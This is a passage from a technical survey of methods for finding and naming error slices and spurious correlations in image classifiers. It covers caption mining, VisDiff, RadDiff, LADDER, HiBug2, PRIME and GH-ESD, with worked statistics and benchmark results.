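One can also caption every image and look for suspicious pairings without checking which images the classifier gets wrong. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025) do this with noun phrases in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*. They extract phrases such as "a big smile" from all the captions, turn each into a vector with a text embedding model, and merge phrases whose vectors lie close together, so that "beaming smile" and "wide smile" count as one feature. A distance limit controls how broad the features are. With a larger limit, "a boy" and "a young man" are grouped together.

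Each image now either has a feature or lacks it. For every pair of features, Zhang and colleagues calculate the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(r₁r₀c₁c₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of images with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only one of them. The r terms count the images with and without the first feature, and the c terms count those with and without the second. Suppose a dataset has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, and the captions mention water for 475 waterbirds and 25 landbirds. Then φ = (475 × 475 − 25 × 25) / (500 × 500) = 0.90.

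A person then reviews the strongest pairs, because most correlations in a dataset are harmless, such as the one between visible teeth and smiles. Zhang and colleagues used both human-written captions and captions generated by LLaVA-NeXT, and found generally consistent correlations.

One example of an overlooked shortcut is the pairing of kites and people in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. People appear in 92.4% of the kite pictures, and a kite classifier was 97.9% accurate with a person present and 94.7% without. Yet the phi coefficient for the pair is only 0.102. Phi must be low when one feature is much rarer than the other. If 2% of pictures showed kites and half showed people, phi could not exceed about 0.14 even if every kite came with a person. Ranking pairs by phi can therefore place a shortcut that affects a rare class far down the list.

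Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, use a different statistic but also leave the errors out. A vision-language model lists keywords for each training image. A keyword qualifies for a class if images with it are more likely to belong to that class than images in general, and the method then picks the qualifying keyword with the highest mutual information:

MI = H(class) − H(class | keyword)

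H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives how much the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class. In the made-up bird dataset, "water" removes 0.71 of a possible 1 bit. If "snow" appeared in only one picture, of a waterbird, it would meet the first condition perfectly but remove only about 0.001 bits, so it would not be chosen over "water".

Seo and colleagues' approach names the spurious cue itself. On a dataset of faces where most young people are women, it returned "woman" for the young class, whereas mining captions of misclassified images would more likely return "man". They argue that finding the opposite concept is not the same as identifying the bias, and they need the cue's name because their next step edits the cue out of images.

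B2T, like Domino, can't find a slice that is missing from the validation images. Choi and Lim point out that if no test image shows a bird away from the ocean, an error-based method will miss the problem, but counts across the whole dataset would still show that birds and ocean appear together. Seo and colleagues report that B2T's results vary widely with the share of bias-conflicting images, while their own method can work on a training set that has none.

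Counting correlations in captions does not show what the classifier learned. A count would flag the pairing of colour and digit in both of Nam and colleagues' coloured-digit experiments, although the pairing did almost no harm in one of them. Counting also misses slices that come from rarity alone. Without the classifier's errors, there is no way to tell which of the remaining pairs matters most. For example, the kite classifier loses about three points when there are no people, which is small compared with the gap for blond men.

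Errors are therefore the better starting point for an existing classifier, provided the validation set contains enough of them. If nobody has trained on the dataset yet, only the counts are available.

### Choices left to the user

The captioner matters most and takes nearly all the computing time. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, Kim and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to caption the 19,867 CelebA validation images, 5 seconds to extract keywords and 33 seconds to score them. They compared ClipCap, BLIP, BLIP-2, CoCa and LLaVA. These captioners differed on the weaker keywords, so the earlier version of the paper suggests combining several.

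Newer captioners also take instructions. Yang and colleagues tried four prompts and recommend "Describe this image in detail" as a good balance between quality and prompt length. A user who suspects the background is causing errors could ask about it directly. This should reduce omissions, but the user must again guess the attribute in advance.

The keyword extractor makes less difference. Kim and colleagues compared YAKE with word counts and with FRAKE, another extractor, and all three found "man" for blond faces and "forest" for waterbirds. "Bamboo" appears in the other two lists but is missing from YAKE's 20 waterbird keywords in the supplement. FRAKE returns clumsy phrases such as "species bamboo forest". Counting words is a reasonable default for single objects and places, but an attribute that exists only as a combination needs an extractor that keeps phrases.

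A score threshold of zero is too lenient for finding slices, although Kim and colleagues did use the keywords with positive scores when they rewrote CLIP's prompts. Twelve of the 20 keywords for blond faces score above zero, including "film", "face" and "hair", and for eight of those twelve, the classifier's accuracy is higher than for blond faces overall.

A higher fixed threshold doesn't solve this, because scores aren't comparable between classes. For blond faces, "man" scores 1.22, and accuracy on images with that keyword is 48 points below the accuracy for the whole class. For landbirds, "beach" scores 2.83, but accuracy drops by only 15 points. Among pictures of toilets from households around the world, "hole" scores only 0.65, yet the classifier got none of the images with "hole" in their captions right. It makes more sense to take the top few keywords in each class and consider each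 one's accuracy and number of images alongside its score.

The last choice is whether to analyse each class separately or pool the errors from all of them. Pooling works badly when an attribute helps one class and hurts another. Classifiers tend to get waterbirds in forests wrong and landbirds in forests right, so in a pooled analysis "forest" would fit many misclassified and many correctly classified images, and its score would shrink. Pooling also lets hard classes dominate. If a classifier does badly on ants of every kind, "ant" may become a keyword even though it doesn't identify which ants are the problem.

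Pooling classes suits a change that affects many of them in the same way. Kim and colleagues did this when they mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. The keywords included "illustration", and accuracy on images with that keyword was 20.5%, against 52.8% overall. Analyzing each of the thousand classes separately would have scattered this finding over many short lists, most of them drawn from a handful of captions.

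## Proposing and ranking differences between two sets of images

A language model can generalise from captions, whereas keyword mining can only return words that recur in them. Given "a man holding a drill" and "a woman with a hairdryer", a language model could generate "people using appliances", a phrase that appears in neither caption. Given captions of both correctly classified and misclassified images, it can also generate descriptions of what separates the two sets. But it will nearly always generate something, so each description has to be checked against the full data.

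### The text-only origin

This approach began with text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built a system, usually called D3, that describes how two collections of text differ. The language model GPT-3 could accept only short prompts at the time, so they gave it five samples from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. They repeated this with different samples until they had 60 candidate descriptions. They then used a second model, the verifier, to test the candidates on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and ranked the candidates by how often each correctly distinguished the two texts.

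D3 was tested on 54 datasets with human-written descriptions. With a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 alone, one of the top five descriptions was close to the human one for only four datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 17, fine-tuning the model as well raised it to 33, and using a larger GPT-3 model raised it to 41.

D3 reported that spam in a dataset of text messages contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues followed up by giving ten of their own research messages, all with links, to a spam filter trained on that dataset. The filter labelled all ten as spam, but none once the links were removed. This kind of intervention is easy with text, because deleting a link leaves the rest of the message unchanged.

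Two collections usually differ in many ways, most of which don't interest the user. The follow-up system, D5, therefore takes the user's goal as input, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, tested it on 300 pairs of collections that differed in a way relevant to the goal and in a more obvious but irrelevant way. When GPT-4 proposed the differences, accuracy was 27% with both the goal and a validator (D5's name for the verifier), 15% with the validator alone, 8% with the goal alone and 5% with neither.

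D5 also sets aside half of each collection for a final check. Zhong and colleagues chose 21 promising descriptions from 3,296, had paid annotators judge them on the unused half, and kept 13 after correcting for the number of tests. The annotators' judgments gave smaller differences than the validator's. The description "mentions lack of legroom" distinguished reviews of a budget airline from those of its parent company by 38 points according to the validator and 16 according to the annotators.

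### VisDiff's two stages

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, adapted the idea to images. Their method, VisDiff, uses a proposer, which suggests descriptions from a small sample, and a ranker, which scores each description on all the images. Given two sets, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random images from each set and caption them with BLIP-2.
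2. Give the captions to GPT-4 and ask for ten concepts that are more often true of A than of B.
3. Repeat with new samples, for three rounds in total.
4. Use CLIP to compute the similarity between each proposed concept and every image in both sets, and rank the concepts by AUROC.
5. Drop any concept whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets (a t-test with a threshold of 0.05).

The AUROC here compares images from A with images from B, so 0.5 means no difference. Suppose A contains three misclassified gulls whose similarities to "a forest" are 0.31, 0.28 and 0.24, and B contains two correctly classified gulls whose similarities are 0.26 and 0.20. The image from A scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

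The ranker is needed because samples of 20 are noisy. If 30% of the images in both sets show a branch, there is about a 6% chance that the sample from A will contain at least five more branches than the sample from B. GPT-4 compares dozens of attributes at once, so a few chance gaps like this are likely in every round. With a thousand images per set, a gap of the same proportion, 25 percentage points, would almost never arise by chance.

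The proposer is needed because CLIP can't suggest phrases. But CLIP takes little compute to run. Scoring 30 concepts on 10,000 images takes about 10,000 image embeddings, whereas asking a question-answering model about each concept in each image would take 300,000 queries.

Even if none of the 30 concepts reflected a real difference, one or two would be expected to pass the significance filter at a threshold of 0.05. VisDiff also doesn't set aside half the data for testing, as D5 does, so it tests concepts on images that include the ones that suggested them. This overlap hardly matters with thousands of images, but it would matter with the roughly 65 misclassified waterbirds in the B2T experiments, where three samples of 20 would cover a large part of the set.

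### Results on known differences

To measure how often VisDiff finds the right answer, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For each of 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two sentences, such as "Men wearing Rolex watches" and "Men wearing Omega watches", and a web search supplied 100 images for each sentence. These 150 pairs are divided equally into easy, medium and hard. The other 37 compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with altered versions, such as sketches or night scenes.

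GPT-4 also marks the answers, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Top-1 accuracy is the average mark for the first answer, and top-5 accuracy uses the best mark among the first five. GPT-4's marks correlated at 0.80 with those of human annotators.

| Proposer | Ranker | Easy, top-1 (%) | Hard, top-1 (%) | Hard, top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reading captions | CLIP | 88 | 61 | 80 |
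| GPT-4V looking at a grid of images | CLIP | 95 | 57 | 74 |
| LLaVA-1.5 looking at a grid of images | CLIP | 71 | 28 | 43 |
| BLIP-2 describing a difference of embeddings | CLIP | 48 | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-4 reading captions | LLaVA-1.5 answering questions about images | 78 | 38 | 62 |
| GPT-4 reading captions | Vicuna-1.5 answering questions about captions | 60 | 31 | 61 |

The first row shows VisDiff, which beat GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, by four points on the hard pairs. That is equivalent to two pairs out of 50, and GPT-4V did better on the easy pairs. The results therefore don't show that captions are better than images in general. Dunlap and colleagues think GPT-4V lost detail because it received 40 images squeezed into one picture.

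The choice of ranker made a bigger difference. The question-answering models output only yes or no, while CLIP's continuous score can separate two images that both roughly fit a concept. Removing the ranker lowered hard top-1 accuracy from 61% to 54%, and top-5 accuracy from 80% to 68%.

The proposer in the fourth row subtracts the average embedding of B from that of A and uses BLIP-2 to turn the result into text. This works when A has something that B lacks, because "clipart of an image" minus "an image" leaves "clipart". The method reached 68% on the altered ImageNet pictures. It fails when each set has its own feature, since "cat" minus "dog" has no clear meaning.

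The rankings also reflect the models of 2023. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies the approach to objects cropped from driving scenes, with the newer SigLIP 2 model as the ranker. Ranking still helped with newer models, as the two-stage version, whose proposer looks at images, beat a single-stage version on all six reported scores, by 3 to 18 points.

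Some of VisDiff's failures come from BLIP-2's captions, which described cupcakes too generically for GPT-4 to detect that one set had buttercream and the other fondant. Other failures come from CLIP, which handles positions such as "to the left of the couch" poorly. A name that is too narrow can also get too high an AUROC. For birds against aeroplanes, "Images of seagulls in flight" scored higher than "birds in flight". Such a name would exclude many of the images that belong in an error slice.

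### Errors on one side, correct predictions on the other

To explain a classifier's mistakes, the user puts the misclassified images in A and the correctly classified ones in B. These sets are less cleanly separated than those in VisDiffBench, where every image in A has the attribute and almost none in B does. For example, a classifier normally gets some waterbirds in forests right and some on lakes wrong.

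Dunlap and colleagues simulated this by swapping images between the sets. Top-1 accuracy on the hard pairs fell from 63% to 49% when 30% of the images were swapped, and it was close to zero when half were swapped, because the sets no longer differed.

Suppose a classifier gets 75% of waterbirds right, and trees appear behind 70% of the misclassified birds and 30% of the others, so the two sets are about as mixed as in the 30% swap. The classifier then gets 56% of the waterbirds with trees right, 19 points below its overall accuracy. If trees appeared behind 48% of the misclassified birds and 37% of the others, the gap would be only about five points, and the sets would be much closer to fully mixed. VisDiff is therefore better suited to large performance gaps than to small ones, unless there are enough images to make a weak difference visible.

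They tried this on ImageNet with two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Set A contained the images that both misclassified, and set B contained correctly classified images. The two highest-ranked descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects".

The comparison pooled all thousand classes, so it could have been picking out hard classes that happen to include people, such as handheld tools. To check this, Dunlap and colleagues ran a separate object detector to find people and compared accuracy only in classes where about half the images contained a person:

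| Classifier | Accuracy with people (%) | Accuracy without people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.8 | 72.3 |
| Both combined | 74.9 | 77.3 |

The drop is real but small, at 2.5 to 3.6 points. It is only about half as large when measured against all the images in those classes, because people appear in roughly half of them. This is well below the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues required in their experiments. The drop also doesn't show that people cause the errors, since pictures with people may be more cluttered.

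The follow-up is still worth copying because the detector was not used to find the description, and the balanced classes removed most of the effect of pooling. It did not test the next three descriptions on the list, including "electronics and appliances", which look more like names for hard classes.

The same method can compare two classifiers if A contains the images that only one of them gets right. On ImageNet's tobacco shop class, CLIP was 96% accurate and ResNet-50 was 50% accurate. VisDiff described the images that only CLIP got right as "Sign hanging from the side of a building". This fits earlier evidence that CLIP responds strongly to written words.

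### RadDiff and repeated rounds

VisDiff almost always fails on chest X-rays. Its top-1 accuracy was 1.8%, equivalent to one pair out of 57, on RadDiffBench, a benchmark of 57 pairs of X-ray sets. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark. GPT-4o proposed 150 differences, and radiologists selected 57 of them, rating 23 as easy, 21 as medium and 13 as hard. The images were sorted into sets based on their written reports.

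RadDiff keeps the two stages and adds components one at a time. The last column of this table gives the highest score of any answer on the full list, whatever its rank.

| Component added | Top-1, all pairs (%) | Top-1, hard pairs (%) | Anywhere on the list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (VisDiff) | 1.8 | 0.0 | 28.9 |
| Captions from CheXagent | 9.6 | 7.7 | 78.1 |
| Ranking by CheXzero | 28.9 | 7.7 | 78.1 |
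| Prompts written for radiology | 29.8 | 7.7 | 84.2 |
| Images shown along with captions | 33.3 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Refinement over repeated rounds | 45.6 | 19.2 | 86.0 |
| Visual search | 47.4 | 23.1 | 90.4 |

CheXagent is a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays, and CheXzero is a CLIP-style embedding model for them. CheXagent's captions helped the proposer list the right answer far more often, but that answer seldom came first. CheXzero ranked the same answers better, which tripled top-1 accuracy and left the "anywhere" score unchanged.

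Refinement produced the next largest gain, about 12 points. After each round, RadDiff returns the highest-scoring differences to the proposer with new samples and asks for improvements. In one case, the true difference was a normal heart size. The top two answers in the first round were about normal blood vessels and bones, but normal heart size ranked first after refinement. Gains levelled off after two or three rounds, probably because the model kept reusing its earlier answers.

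For visual search, the proposer draws a rectangle around the region that supports each leading difference, and the next round uses enlarged crops of those regions. This raised top-1 accuracy by 1.8 points, equivalent to getting one more pair right, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

The hard pairs stay at 23% partly because the findings are subtle, such as raised pressure in the veins of the lungs. Two of the 13 also involve change over time. One compares a "stable" consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) with one that has worsened, a difference that a single X-ray can't show.

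When Shen and colleagues gave the proposer the radiologists' own reports and used refinement, top-1 accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 42% and top-5 accuracy to 65%. This test favors the method because those reports also determined which set each image belonged to. The percentages are also rough, since there are only 13 hard pairs and each accounts for almost eight points.

Shen and colleagues also used RadDiff to examine a classifier that predicts a patient's recorded race from an X-ray. They compared images that it confidently classified as White with those it confidently classified as Asian. The leading differences for White patients included the positions of catheters and breathing tubes, and those for Asian patients included normal findings. They conclude that the classifier relies on such non-anatomical cues, but the comparison shows only that the two sets differ. The full list for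 Asian patients also contains both "well-expanded lungs" and "low lung volumes", so not every item can be trusted.

Other recent systems revise their questions as well as their answers. For example, *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes an agent that adapts its questions to the failures of the model it tests.

Each round of revision keeps the differences that scored well on the same images, so the final list can overfit to chance patterns in those images. RadDiffBench does not measure this risk. Checking the final list on held-out images, as D5 does with text, would guard against it.

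### LADDER: proposals that come with a test

VisDiff compares images without using the classifier's internal representations. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts from those representations and trains a map from them to a joint image–text embedding space. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones to get a difference, Δ. It then retrieves the sentences whose embeddings have the largest dot products with Δ, 200 of them for everyday photographs. The sentences come from captions or, for X-rays, from radiologists' reports. For waterbirds, they include "a seagull sitting on a rock in the ocean" and others about docks and boats.

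GPT-4o then reads the sentences without seeing any images. It proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes several test sentences for each one. LADDER averages the embeddings of each attribute's test sentences and scores every image in the class against this average. Images that score below a threshold count as lacking the attribute, and they form an error slice if their error rate is at least 10% above that of the class.

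LADDER describes what correctly classified images have and misclassified ones lack, so it returns "ocean" where B2T returns "forest". This makes it suitable for slices whose images all lack the same feature. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, LADDER proposed chest drains, and the classifier's accuracy was about 98% on images that scored as having a drain and 31% on the rest.

These gaps are probably inflated, because LADDER uses the same representation to propose an attribute and to test it. If the test sentences point roughly along Δ, images with low scores will tend to be misclassified, whatever they show. For example, LADDER reports that the classifier correctly classifies 97.3% of flying waterbirds and 68.6% of other waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built no link between flight and background into the dataset, so the score may be measuring water instead of flight. The finding about drains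 is more reliable, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already found a similar pattern using X-rays labelled for drains.

LADDER can also avoid the problem by using recorded metadata. For a breast cancer classifier, Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o details such as patients' ages and image settings, then formed the groups from the recorded values. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones. Because the patients were grouped by recorded age, errors in embedding-based grouping cannot explain this gap.

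The language model helps most when the pattern is a relation that single keywords would miss. In a made-up dataset, every image of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and GPT-4o identified the arrangement from captions that described it. The results depend on the quality of the text. On everyday photographs, descriptions from LLaVA worked about as well as the usual captions, but on X-rays the radiologists' reports gave better results than generated descriptions. The language model calls cost about $28 in total.

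### Describing one set at a time

*ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) describes a single set of images without comparing it with another. The method starts with the topics of content, background and style. A language model writes a question about one of them, a vision-language model answers it for ten random images, and the language model condenses the answers into a guess, such as "the desert is golden yellow". WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific, supplies broader terms such as "warm colour".

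The method then checks the guesses on the whole set, starting with the broadest. CLIP compares each image with phrases that support the guess and phrases that contradict it, and the method keeps the guess only if the supporting phrases match better for at least 80% of the images. Confirmed guesses lead to new questions, so "desert" may lead to a question about colour and then one about shade.

In a study with 198 participants, the descriptions scored 4.29 out of 5 for clarity and 3.76 for accuracy. Riccio and colleagues also gave VisDiff the confirmed facts about each set instead of captions. This raised top-1 accuracy on the hard pairs of VisDiffBench from 61% to 66% and top-5 accuracy from 80% to 82%. The gain in top-1 accuracy equals two or three pairs.

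The 80% rule is poorly suited to finding error slices. If 60% of the misclassified waterbirds had trees behind them, the method would not mention the trees, although they might be the most useful thing to know. A user could lower the threshold, but would still need to describe the correctly classified images to find out which statements apply mainly to the errors.

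## Starting from attributes that a language model proposes

The methods so far start with images and look for words afterwards. Other methods start with a list of attributes that might matter, such as background, pose or lighting. They label every image for each attribute, then look for labels on which the classifier does badly. Each slice has a name from the start, and its performance gap can be computed directly from the labels. However, these methods can go wrong if the list omits an attribute that matters or if the labels are inaccurate.

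### HiBug and HiBug2

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) asked ChatGPT for attributes relevant to a task and used pretrained vision-language models to label the images. Each slice had a single attribute. For a model that locates people's joints in photographs, HiBug proposed hair colour, eye colour and height, but not whether an object hid part of the body. The labels for age included "young", "teens" and "12". A photograph of a twelve-year-old could get any of these, which would split related errors across three slices.

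The successor is more systematic. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, work in five steps:

1. Ask a GPT model for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole (such as sharpness). Some prompts show it pairs of images and ask how they differ, and others ask what could blur the line between two similar classes.
2. Write a fixed set of labels for each attribute, and add any that a sample of the images shows to be missing.
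3. Have the model label every image, with "not visible" as an option.
4. Calculate the classifier's accuracy on every combination of labels that has at least ten images.
5. Keep the combinations on which accuracy is at least 20 points below the overall figure, and drop any that do better than a broader slice containing them.

Labelling takes over 95% of the time, about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 requests running in parallel. It only has to happen once per dataset, so testing a second classifier takes seconds.

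Chen and colleagues tried this on five kinds of bear from ImageNet, including teddy bears, with 850 images of each. Using combinations of three attributes, they found 1,086 error slices for a small network (ResNet-18) and 499 for CLIP. In one slice, ResNet-18 confused white teddy bears that weren't holding anything with polar bears.

Each of the 1,086 slices contains at least ten images, which adds up to at least 10,860, but they are drawn from only 4,250 images. The slices must therefore overlap heavily, so they are not 1,086 separate faults. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose by about two points on slices that shared one of the two labels, but fell by about four points on the rest.

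### More combinations, fewer images in each

If each of n attributes has m labels, there are C(n, k) · mᵏ ways to combine k attributes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes from n. The table uses 72 attributes, the most that Chen and colleagues tried in their speed tests, and assumes three labels per attribute and 850 images of a class, spread evenly.

| Attributes combined | Possible combinations | Average images in each |
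|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 283 |
| 2 | 23,004 | 94 |
| 3 | 1,610,280 | 31 |
| 4 | 83,331,990 | 10 |

Real labels are uneven, so many combinations are empty and a few are large. Adding a label to a slice can never increase its number of images, and HiBug2 uses this to save time. If only eight pictures show a white teddy bear at night, the search can skip every narrower version of that slice. This made HiBug2 about 510 times faster than brute force for four attributes. The search can't skip slices based on accuracy in the same way, because accuracy can rise or fall as a slice gets narrower.

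A faster search can still find error slices that arise by chance. If a classifier is 78% accurate, it has about a 5% chance of getting five or fewer right out of ten randomly picked images, and accuracy that low is enough for the group to count as an error slice. About 48 of a thousand unrelated groups of ten would qualify this way, so the results need a correction for the number of tests or a check on new images.

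### Tagging first with PRIME

In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) replaced the language model with the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), which tags the objects, actions and colours it detects in an image. For each class, they kept the frequent tags, around a hundred, and tried every combination of up to four.

A combination of tags counts as a failure if it has enough images (30 in one experiment), its accuracy is at least 30 points below that of the class, and every tag is necessary. A tag is necessary if removing it raises accuracy by at least ten points in a combination of two tags, five points in a combination of three, or 2.5 points in a combination of four. This requirement excludes descriptions padded with irrelevant words.

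Their best example is a classifier of 17 kinds of animal that recognised 86% of apes. These are its accuracies on new images of apes:

| Tags present | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| hang | 70.1 |
| branch | 69.2 |
| black | 73.2 |
| hang, branch | 56.3 |
| hang, black | 56.3 |
| branch, black | 54.7 |
| hang, branch, black | 41.2 |

A method that scores one keyword at a time would find a drop of 13 to 17 points and miss the much larger one.

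The search took under five minutes and returned 132 failures, of which 36 had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and 4 had four. About 86% still showed a drop of at least 25 points on new images, so most were not flukes. The names can be ambiguous, though, because a tag doesn't specify what it applies to. In a picture tagged "fox", "zoo" and "white", the white thing may be the fox or something behind it.

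### Searching with a person in the loop

HiBug2 and PRIME search a fixed set of images. HiBug2 also predicts error slices that are missing from the set, either by replacing one label in a known error slice with the most similar label or by prompting GPT for likely failures. ResNet-18 did 7.6% worse than usual on slices predicted by the first method and 18.4% worse on those predicted by the second.

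*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, which helps a user find new images that a model gets wrong. The user describes a topic in words, CLIP retrieves matching images, and the user marks the model's errors. The next search mixes the topic's embedding with the embeddings of images to find similar failures. A GPT model suggests further topics.

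This search found significantly more failures than a non-adaptive one across 12 topics, with 100 retrievals per topic. In the user studies, participants found coherent failures in state-of-the-art models for several tasks. AdaVision was also more effective than an interactive CLIP search without the adaptive step.

The human judgments protect against wrong labels, but they don't give a performance gap, because the search heads for failures on purpose.

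### Text in place of images

The user can start without any test images if the classifier was trained on CLIP's image embeddings, as in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023). Such a classifier takes a CLIP embedding as input, so the user can give it the embedding of a text, such as "a photo of a gull in a bamboo forest", and check whether it predicts "waterbird".

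It isn't obvious that this should work, because CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap is nearly the same vector for every class and is perpendicular to the directions in which images differ.

Suppose the first two numbers in a vector stand for water and trees, and the third separates images from texts. A picture has the vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.9) and its caption has (0.6, 0.2, 0.1). The third number is about 0.9 for every picture, so it doesn't help tell the birds apart, and training with a penalty on large weights leaves its weight near zero. With weights of (1, −1, 0), the picture and the caption both score 0.4.

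The match is looser in practice. A linear classifier for 80 everyday objects had an F1 of 0.68 on images and 0.54 on their captions. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average text embedding from each caption embedding, raised the caption F1 to 0.62.

On Waterbirds, the text prompts predicted an accuracy of 32.6% for waterbirds on land and 70.3% for landbirds on water. The actual accuracies on images were 32.3% and 65.2%. To identify the cue itself, Zhang and colleagues used the prompts to average the effect of adding a word over many combinations of the other attributes. They found that "ocean" raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31, while "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19.

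Text probes can also indicate error slices that don't exist. In a dataset of coloured shapes, the classifier had seen only orange triangles and green squares in training. Its accuracy on pink triangles was estimated at 50% from text prompts, but was 98.6% on real images. Zhang and colleagues add that properties such as texture and orientation are hard to put into words. I would treat a text probe as an easy way to choose which images to collect.

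### Starting from the task description

When the classifier isn't built on CLIP and the user has no labelled images, *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, CVPR 2025) can start from only a description of the task and its classes. A language model (Llama 3.1 8B) proposes attributes for each class and several values for each attribute. For birdhouses, one attribute is shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. The language model writes a caption for each value, and a search retrieves 20 images per caption, either from a collection of 12 million web images or through Bing.

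The bias score is the classifier's accuracy on one value of an attribute minus its average accuracy on the others. If a classifier recognised 9 of 20 spherical birdhouses, 17 of 20 rectangular ones and 15 of 20 cylindrical ones, "spherical" would score 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35. Guimard and colleagues found negative scores for spherical birdhouses and for minibuses at night.

They tested the method on datasets with annotated attributes, counting any accuracy difference above five points as a known bias. For a face model on CelebA, the Bing version found 12.3% of these biases in the right direction and 6.9% in the wrong direction, and missed the rest. B2T, which had labelled images, found 4.5% in the right direction and 3.1% in the wrong direction.

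The results on ImageNet are less encouraging. For ResNet-50, the version using the web collection got the direction right for 11.2% of known biases and wrong for 11.3%, so when it flagged a known bias, it was right about half the time. B2T did no better, with 2.4% right and 2.2% wrong.

Small samples are probably one reason. With 20 images per caption, a single image changes accuracy by five points, which is also the threshold for calling a difference a bias. Retrieval errors are probably another. If a search for spherical birdhouses returns lanterns, the classifier will be marked wrong for not calling them birdhouses. Such errors are most likely for unusual combinations, which users would most want to test. On CelebA, Guimard and colleagues also found that CLIP struggled to retrieve the right images when a caption combined two attributes.

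### Relations between objects

The December 2025 paper *GH-ESD* uses whole sentences to describe failures of object detectors, which have to find and box every object in a picture, because lists of labels fit some of these failures poorly. For example, "bicycle partially occluded by a person" includes what is in front of the bicycle, which "bicycle" plus "occluded" leaves out. A language model writes some of the sentences given only the task. For the others, a vision-language model captions regions of sample images, and a language model turns the recurring attributes into sentences.

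The vision-language model then judges how well each region fits each sentence. It answers yes or no, and its raw scores for the two words, z, give a number between 0 and 1:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the sentence describes a real failure, errors should become more common as c rises. The test takes the regions with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and fits a line to errors against c within a sliding window. The sentence passes if the slope exceeds 0.2 in any window.

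The rule is lenient because one steep window is enough to satisfy it. In a window of five regions with scores from 0.90 to 0.94, a single error on the top-scoring region gives a slope of 20. The rule could also reject a real slice on which the detector does equally badly at every score above 0.5. But a rank correlation with a significance requirement did about as well in the paper's tests (an F1 of 0.78 against 0.77), so the results don't seem to depend on the leniency.

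The same paper introduced GESD, a benchmark of about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three experienced researchers looked through the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. They defined 21 error slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices.

| Method | Precision at 10 on detection |
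|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.73 |
| HiBug2 | 0.63 |
| HiBug, adapted to objects | 0.31 |
| FACTS, adapted to detection | 0.28 |

HiBug and HiBug2 both ran with GPT-5.2 here, so the gap between them comes from how they build and assign labels, not from a better language model. GH-ESD's lead over HiBug2, with the same language model, is only 0.01 in precision at 5 (0.78 against 0.77). They differ more clearly in how much a person has to read. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, 74% of them relevant to a true slice, while HiBug2 returned 3,666, 36% of them relevant.

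GESD replaces the detectors' predictions with the correct answers wherever an error falls outside the defined slices, so every remaining error belongs to a slice that experts had already named. Scores on a detector's unedited errors would probably be lower.

### Attributes that nobody suspects

When asked how a vision model might fail, a language model will mostly repeat failures that people have already written about. For object detectors, it will suggest night scenes, small objects and occlusion. It is much less likely to propose a quirk of one particular dataset, which is often what a user most needs to find.

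GH-ESD scored the two sources of sentences separately. Sentences from the language model's general knowledge reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, those drawn from the images reached 0.21, and the two together reached 0.73. The GESD benchmark may favor general knowledge, because human experts wrote its answers and would tend to think of the same failures as a language model trained on human writing. It also can't show how many slices the experts didn't suspect would be missed by either source.

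Showing the images to the model helps it propose useful attributes. HiBug2 found that the vision-language model BLIP mistook black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something like a zoo's iron fence. The attribute that exposed this error was whether the picture contained a man-made object, which seems irrelevant to identifying bears. LADDER goes further by using the classifier's errors to choose what the language model reads.

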